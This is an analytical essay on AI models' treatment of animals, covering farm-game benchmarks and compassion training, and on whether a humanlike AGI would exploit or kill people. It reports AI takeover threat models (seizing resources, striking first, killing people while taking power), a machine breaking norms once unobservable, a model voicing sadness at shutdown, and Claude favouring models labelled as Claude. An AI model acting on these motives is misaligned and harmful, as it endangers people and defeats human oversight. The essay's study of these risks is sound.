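| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The last two models answer without reasoning first, and mentioning morality in the instructions made no significant difference to them. The six reasoning models with comparable results all drove over more than 84 per cent of the animals when the instructions didn't mention morality, and far fewer when they did. Claude Haiku 4.5 called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" when morality wasn't mentioned, but when it was, the model reasoned that a moral agent would use two units of fuel to spare a pig.

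The researchers can't tell whether the models spared animals to improve their score or because the word "morality" reminded them that animals matter. The word didn't significantly reduce theft of the neighbour's corn, perhaps because the game never paused for a question about theft. Some models also described the task as a game, although the instructions told them to treat it as real. This may partly explain the high kill rates, since no real pig was involved.

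#### Wild and farmed animals

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Boars fared worse than pigs in every model. Brazilek and colleagues suspect the models were protecting the farmer's property, though opossums and mice may also have fared badly because farmers consider them pests.

This seems to conflict with the 2025 results, in which models excused harm to farmed animals but not to others. The others in that test were cats, dogs and dolphins, which people love, while the wild animals in the pasture included mice and boars. Both results would make sense if the models had learned that people put pets first, then valuable livestock, then pests. In the farm game, animals that belonged to the farm were also safer than those that were merely in the way, which resembles the difference between exploitation and displacement in human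 history.

#### What a few lines of instructions can change

The game's instructions included four points about driving, left over from an earlier version, and none of the four mentioned animals. When the researchers removed them, Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from about 18 per cent to 3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39 to 4. Harmless filler of the same length did not raise the kill rate as the driving points had, and no single point accounted for the change. With the driving points in place, Gemini's reasoning more often resembled that of an operator following rules.

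The finding that Gemini killed 39 per cent of the animals it met therefore applies only to one set of instructions. In the shorter version, the models at the two extremes stayed there, and the effects of mentioning morality and of an animal being wild persisted. But of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel agent test and worst on the tractor test, so neither test measures general kindness to animals.

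People also behave differently when their options change or someone is watching, as players do in dictator games. But it would be strange for a person to start running over pigs because of four lines of driving instructions. If copying human drives made a machine's concern steadier than a language model's, that would be a reason to copy them, but we can't learn from language models whether it would.

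Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to make AI more compassionate towards animals, led the work on HarvestBench and wrote the travel test with Sentient Futures and two university researchers. Poor results support its case for more such work, which gives it an interest in the outcome. Both tests count purchases or dead animals automatically, which leaves little room for biased scoring, but the authors chose the scenarios and decided which outings were cruel.

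### Training a model to care

CaML has also tried to make models more compassionate towards animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 invented documents in which concern for animals was a normal part of good decisions. This model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40 per cent for a version trained on compassionate answers to questions. The comparison was uneven because the model trained on documents learned from about 27 times as much relevant text.

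The advantage didn't last. After both versions trained on 5,000 unrelated examples of ordinary instructions, they scored 52.2 and 51.7 per cent. A company that taught a model compassion early could lose much of the effect by continuing to train it.

A more hopeful result is that compassion seemed to extend to people. The documents never mentioned people, but models trained on them scored higher on compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density, even after further training. The result comes from one small model and a 15-question test. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy were among the funders.

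Human writing may also be kinder to animals than the farm game suggests. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested two models trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Both assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring animal welfare on 48 of 50 questions, perhaps because most people who write about animal welfare support it. Further training on short passages strengthened this tendency when the passages made firm claims, and weakened it when they contained hedged claims or concrete sensory detail.

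### Models that claim to be conscious

People often deny that the animals they eat have minds. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), Kim, Street and colleagues, most of them at Google, found that three small models rated the minds of animals at an average of 4.04 out of 10, compared with 6.25 from a sample of people. When the researchers strengthened a pattern of internal activity that makes a model say it is conscious, the models' average rose to 7.54.

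The researchers think that training models not to claim consciousness has accidentally made them deny it elsewhere. But the change was indiscriminate. The score for technology rose from 1.88 to 6.82, so the models hadn't become better judges of what animals feel. The researchers also didn't test whether the models would treat animals better, and meat eaters who learn that pigs are clever often keep eating meat.

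*Consciousness Cluster* describes a related experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 to say it was conscious. The model then showed more empathy towards humans, which its training examples hadn't taught it. But it also said AI systems deserved moral status, and it sometimes expressed sadness at being shut down. It remained helpful, though a powerful machine with interests of its own could have more reason to put them ahead of people's interests.

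### How models treat other models

Language models increasingly manage, check and experiment on one another, so some now have power over others. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven such situations. In one, a model saw a reviewer insult its subordinate and could offer comfort. In another, it could give up computer time so that a co-worker could finish a task. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as if it cared about the other model 38 per cent of the time, and the other four models did so 27 to 32 per cent of the time.

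The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or in its fellowship programme, so Claude's first place calls for a little caution, though they also reported less flattering results. When Claude designed experiments on other models, it voiced more concern for larger ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between size and concern. It once reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". Larger models may be more likely to have feelings, if any do, so the greater concern could be a sensible precaution, but it could also be another case of ranking others by something like mental capacity.

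Claude also favoured models that the researchers had labelled as Claude. When it could share resources, it did so 51 per cent of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, but only 15 per cent of the time with another Claude labelled as GPT. It usually explained its choices without mentioning the label.

Cassel and colleagues don't claim that concern for the other model caused any of this behaviour. Claude might have been imitating human manners or avoiding anything that looked like harm. It also protected the subjects of its experiments more often when the user described the work as research on AI welfare. The tests had no human recipients, so they don't show whether Claude would have treated a person more like a large model or a small one.

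## Whether a humanlike AGI without human needs would exploit people

Planters enslaved people for their labour, and farmers raise animals for meat. A machine that runs on electricity has no use for meat, and one that could build and direct its own robots would have little use for human workers. A hopeful reader might therefore say that slavery and farming are poor evidence about how a humanlike AGI would treat people.

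This argument has some merit. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, a landowner needed 60 sacks of grain a year to feed and guard a slave. If a robot did the same work for 30 sacks, the landowner would have no reason to keep the man enslaved. But he would also have no reason to feed him, and he might want the man's hut and garden for something else.

People have also harmed or controlled the weak for reasons unrelated to labour or food:

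| Motive | Human case | Could an AGI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Planters bought captives to grow sugar and cotton | At first, if it needed people to keep it running. Probably not once it had good robots |
| Bodies | Farmers raise animals for meat and eggs | Not for food, but it might want people as research subjects |
| Land and resources | Settlers drove Indians from their valleys in California | Yes, because almost any goal takes energy, materials and space |
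| Fear of resistance | The Soviet Union shot captured Polish officers | Yes, while people could switch it off or build a rival |
| Indifference | Shoppers bought slave-grown sugar without thinking of slaves | Yes, if its sympathy didn't respond to people |
| Affection | Parents raise babies, and owners adore pugs that struggle to breathe | Yes. Its designers would hope for this, but an affectionate machine could still control people or misjudge what was good for them |

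The argument that an AGI without human needs wouldn't exploit people is strongest for the use of their bodies, and it might take years to become true of their labour. An early AGI would probably depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips, and until it could replace them it would have a plantation owner's motive to force them to work. If several AGIs wanted the same workers, people might at least be able to leave a harsh one for a milder one, as some peasants left for towns after the Black Death.

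Copying human social drives would also give the machine needs that only people could meet, such as approval. In his 2026 notes on alignment, Byrnes imagines a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) that wanted admiration above all. It would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more than anyone has ever adored anything. The machine would keep people alive and under control because their minds were useful to it, much as a farmer keeps hens for their eggs. The argument from need is therefore more reassuring about a machine with no social drives than about a humanlike one.

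### When horses stopped being useful

Being useful also helps keep the weak alive, as Wolfe's comparison of slaves and Native Americans showed. An AGI that didn't need people would lack most of the motive to exploit them, but it would still have a motive to displace them, because people use energy, metal and space that it might want.

Horses are a fairly recent case of a useful animal that people stopped needing. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, and feeding them took about a quarter of the country's cropland. Cars, lorries and tractors took over their work, and by 1960 only about three million were left. Owners had nothing against horses, but they bred fewer foals and sold many older animals for slaughter, and farmers used the land for other things.

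In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies to people who point out that humans haven't killed all the cows. He says humans keep cows partly because they can't yet take a cow apart and make something more useful from the pieces. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did. He thinks the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. People would be safe with an AI that enjoyed having them around, provided it preferred them to anything else it could make from the same matter.

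Humans differ from horses in ways that weaken the comparison. Horses were numerous because people bred them, so their numbers would have fallen even if every owner had been kind. Humans don't need an employer's permission to have children, and losing their jobs wouldn't by itself make them die out. They also own property, run governments and can fight back, although that could make them seem more dangerous to an AGI than horses ever seemed to people. Engineers would also choose an AGI's drives, whereas horses had no say in what their owners cared about. The fall in horse numbers is therefore weak evidence that an AGI would kill people, but it shows how quickly a creature can lose the protection of being useful.

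### How cheap kindness would be

One reason for optimism is that an AGI might have plenty without taking what people need. A settler who spared an Indian valley gave up a farm, but a machine that could use the resources of other planets and stars would lose almost nothing by leaving people the Earth. Buchanan and Powell expect people's moral concern to widen when they are safe and have enough, which is also grounds for hope.

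A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that the universe's "absurd abundance of resources" would let groups with different values each live as they liked. The commenter adds that people's selfish wishes are mostly about their own lives, not about how all the matter in the universe is arranged. If a humanlike AGI inherited such wishes, it might be fairly easy to satisfy.

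Soares replies that an AI with no concern for people could take both the Earth and the rest of the universe, so it wouldn't have to choose between them. He recalls, without having checked recently, that burning a square metre of the living world gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. On that figure, burning every living thing would give a machine as much energy as collecting sunlight over the same area for ten days. A completely indifferent machine might still do it, but even a slight reason not to could be enough to stop it.

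A commenter under *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice* raises a harder objection by asking how many of your children would have to face starvation before you would kill a dog for meat. Most people would presumably not wait for many. An AI that could turn all matter into descendants it loved as people love their children would always have a use for the Earth that it cared about more than sparing people. So abundance makes kindness require little sacrifice only if the machine's other wants can eventually be satisfied.

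### Christiano, Shulman and Soares on slight concern

Soares wrote his essay about an AI that didn't care about people at all. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that the important question was whether an AI would care a tiny amount. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by a trillionth to a billionth, mainly because keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. He thought people would willingly spend much more than that on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in.

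Christiano still thought there was roughly an even chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. AIs at war with each other might take resources from people to avoid losing. A weak AI might kill many people while taking over, because it couldn't be sure of winning otherwise. An AI might also dislike people, or want the Earth in particular for a giant data centre.

Competition could greatly increase what an AI would have to give up to spare people. Suppose that sparing them would delay a lone AI by a month, and that it would lose a billionth of everything it would ever have as a result. If the same delay let a rival take 1 per cent of those resources, the AI would lose ten million times as much. It would then be in a similar position to an egg farmer who wants to give his hens more room but sells to the same shops as a farmer who crowds them.

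Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what an indifferent AI would do. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also doubts that slight concern would save the people now alive. Humans who try to preserve nature might change it to stop wild animals from suffering, or to suit their own taste, and an AI might similarly preserve an improved imitation of humanity.

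Carl Shulman, another longtime writer on AI risk, largely agreed with Christiano. He pointed out that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who predicts near-certain death ought to be right about it. Similarly, he said, climate activists shouldn't claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

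Soares argued that an AI would want to get rid of people because they might build a rival superintelligence. Shulman replied that it could assign several superintelligent police to every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources. This would keep people alive, but more closely guarded than prisoners.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice* treats a related exchange between Christiano and Soares as unresolved. Christiano argued that people care a little about what weak creatures want. Since humans are the only highly intelligent creatures anyone has observed, he saw no reason to assume that such concern is rare. Soares thought that most of the many ways to care about a weaker creature would go badly for it. For example, an AI that granted everyone's wishes might ruin all but the most careful people. Christiano expected a kind agent to notice that people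 objected to its help and try something else. The argument made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive and alter them instead of killing them.

The human record gives Christiano some support. In Britain, switching from caged to barn eggs adds about £2.40 a year to the cost of producing one person's eggs. For someone earning £30,000, that is less than one ten-thousandth of their income, but it is still about 80,000 times the share of resources, one billionth, that an AI might have to give up to spare humanity. People who won't pay the extra to get hens out of cages might still make the much smaller sacrifice, if it occurred to them.

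### Greenblatt's estimate

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, attempts to quantify the dispute. Greenblatt supposes that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have seized nearly all power. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that they would have some slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because another powerful being might reward them for it. But he sees about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be racing each other, or they might simply neglect to keep people alive, since human organizations are bad at attending to their smallest priorities.

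That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that slight concern would stop the AIs' industrial growth from killing most people. Greenblatt then adds the people AIs might kill to take power, and a small chance that AIs would actively want people dead. He expects about half of humanity to die after a takeover, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort, and every figure in them is a guess. They are most useful for separating the deaths that a machine's slight concern for people could prevent from those it couldn't. A machine that cared a little might avoid wrecking people's habitat as it built factories, but it would probably still kill people if that helped it win. It might also spare people but little else. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter.

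In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with him about the likely pattern of deaths. Levin thinks people would fight back long before industry killed them by accident, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. But the ability to fight back might not protect people, because the threat of retaliation restrains a captor only while the other side can carry it out. An AGI that could disarm people in one attack would therefore have a reason to strike first. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans describes the fear that a superintelligence might kill everyone to protect itself, and says it isn't hard to imagine people doing the same, "given how we treat each other".

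### Whom copied instincts would count

Christiano and Soares were arguing about AIs in general. A humanlike AGI should have much more than slight concern for people, because its designers would have copied the drives behind human compassion. But those drives would protect people only if people triggered them.

Byrnes worries that a machine's drives could respond to too few things or too many. If they didn't respond to humans, the machine might be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. If they responded to too many things, it might use resources that people needed to look after teddy bears instead.

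Human detectors for faces and voices reliably lead people to care about their families but not about bacteria. Whether people care about creatures between these extremes depends a lot on culture and on what they find pleasant to believe. Someone who thinks of bees as little automatons might start caring about them after reading a blog post or noticing that friends care, and someone who cares about bees can also stop.

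Byrnes gives a stranger and, he admits, speculative example. He suspects that until some time between 1300 and 800 BC, adults in the Near East reacted to realistic images as if they were alive. This might explain why people in Mesopotamia fed and dressed statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, people with much the same innate detectors as ours had a very different moral circle.

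Engineers therefore couldn't rule out exploitation by checking before release that a machine responded to human faces. Its sense of who deserves sympathy could change as it learned, and it might have a motive to let that happen. On Byrnes's account, people stop sympathizing when sympathy is painful. A machine that wanted the land people lived on might similarly find it more comfortable to think of them as simple mechanisms. It would have some evidence for this view, because people would be slow and predictable by its standards.

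### When nobody could catch the machine

Byrnes's other worry is that a machine might stop following norms once nobody could catch it breaking them. He went back and forth on this for a long time, and he presents it as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, using his own honesty as the example.

When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist points out that he has this thought only because getting caught seems possible. A superintelligence could plan lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would not imagine getting caught. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame each other, but would fail to do so in a machine far more powerful than everyone else.

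Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that people can often tell who really cares about them, and that those who only pretend to care do less well as a result. Caring is therefore an advantage, at least while other people can see through a pretence. An AGI whose thoughts people couldn't read would not face that pressure, though a drive to care that its designers had already built in might last without it.

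The optimist replies that Byrnes has misread his own motives. Byrnes dreads getting caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, yet annoying people in public hardly bothers him when he is confident he's right. So he seems to care less about his reputation than about being honest and correct, which are part of how he sees himself. People also try to behave in ways that Jesus or a favourite cartoon character would admire, and they can't win that admiration by brainwashing anyone. An AGI with this kind of pride might behave well even when nobody is watching.

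The pessimist doubts that such pride would last. People with no social contact, or with unchecked power over others, do start to behave badly or irrationally, so pride may need some real approval and disapproval to sustain it. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, "stayed pretty sane and humble". The example isn't very persuasive, because Lee still had to win elections and attract foreign investors, and his government held some of its opponents for years without trial.

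Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but that "it's not automatic". He thinks whether they do depends on how a person or machine comes to be proud of something. In his example, Bob is proud of his knowledge of wine. Bob may have taken up wine because people he admired liked it, or he may have loved the taste and come to admire others who shared his enthusiasm.

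Byrnes is wary of building an AGI that gets its pride from people it admires, because it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He would rather start from something the machine enjoyed for its own sake. If it loved understanding things and hated confusion, it might become proud of being truthful. He is still unsure how this works in people. The plan he bases on this idea is his current favourite, although he says he hates it and expects it to fail.

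Human behaviour fits his conclusion fairly well. Secrecy made most players of the dictator game selfish, but the people who hid Jews helped them even though they had to do it in secret. But slaveholders had pride too, and many saw themselves as kind and honourable masters even while they had people whipped. Pride can survive without an audience, but it protects the weak only if it is pride in something good for them. For example, a machine proud of its honesty might take people's land without ever lying to them.

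Byrnes suggests that people come to be proud of compassion because they learn from experience that it is good to have compassionate people around, so they admire compassion and want to see it in themselves. An AGI that had never needed anyone's compassion might not learn this. If so, its lack of human needs would remove one motive for exploitation but also one of the ways that people become kind.

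### Outside the human range

Comparisons with people are of limited use if, as Byrnes expects, a humanlike AGI falls well outside the human range. He suggests engineers might realistically hope to understand the 20 per cent of the brain's social circuitry that produces 80 per cent of human social behaviour. They might not learn what the rest does until they have built a machine without it.

The inference that a humanlike AGI would exploit people is weaker if it lacks human needs. Planters grew up among other planters, would have lost their living if they had freed their slaves, and feared revolt. A machine with no spite, no debts and no serious rivals might never face the temptations they gave in to.

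It also weakens the optimistic inference. The mothers in Paris who kept their babies and the people who hid Jews were often responding to someone in front of them. A machine that knew billions of people mainly through data might never have that kind of contact with any of them.

Greater intelligence might not make up for this. Byrnes sees no obvious connection between intelligence and goodness in people. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and apparently good to everyone, with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted racist ideas about intelligence. Even if clever people were kinder, Byrnes would hesitate to assume the same of a machine so unlike them.

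An AGI might also be able to rewrite its own code, and so could move further from the human range after its designers had finished. Hinton expects a machine with a maternal instinct to choose not to change it, but a machine whose instincts were slightly wrong would have much the same reason to keep them.
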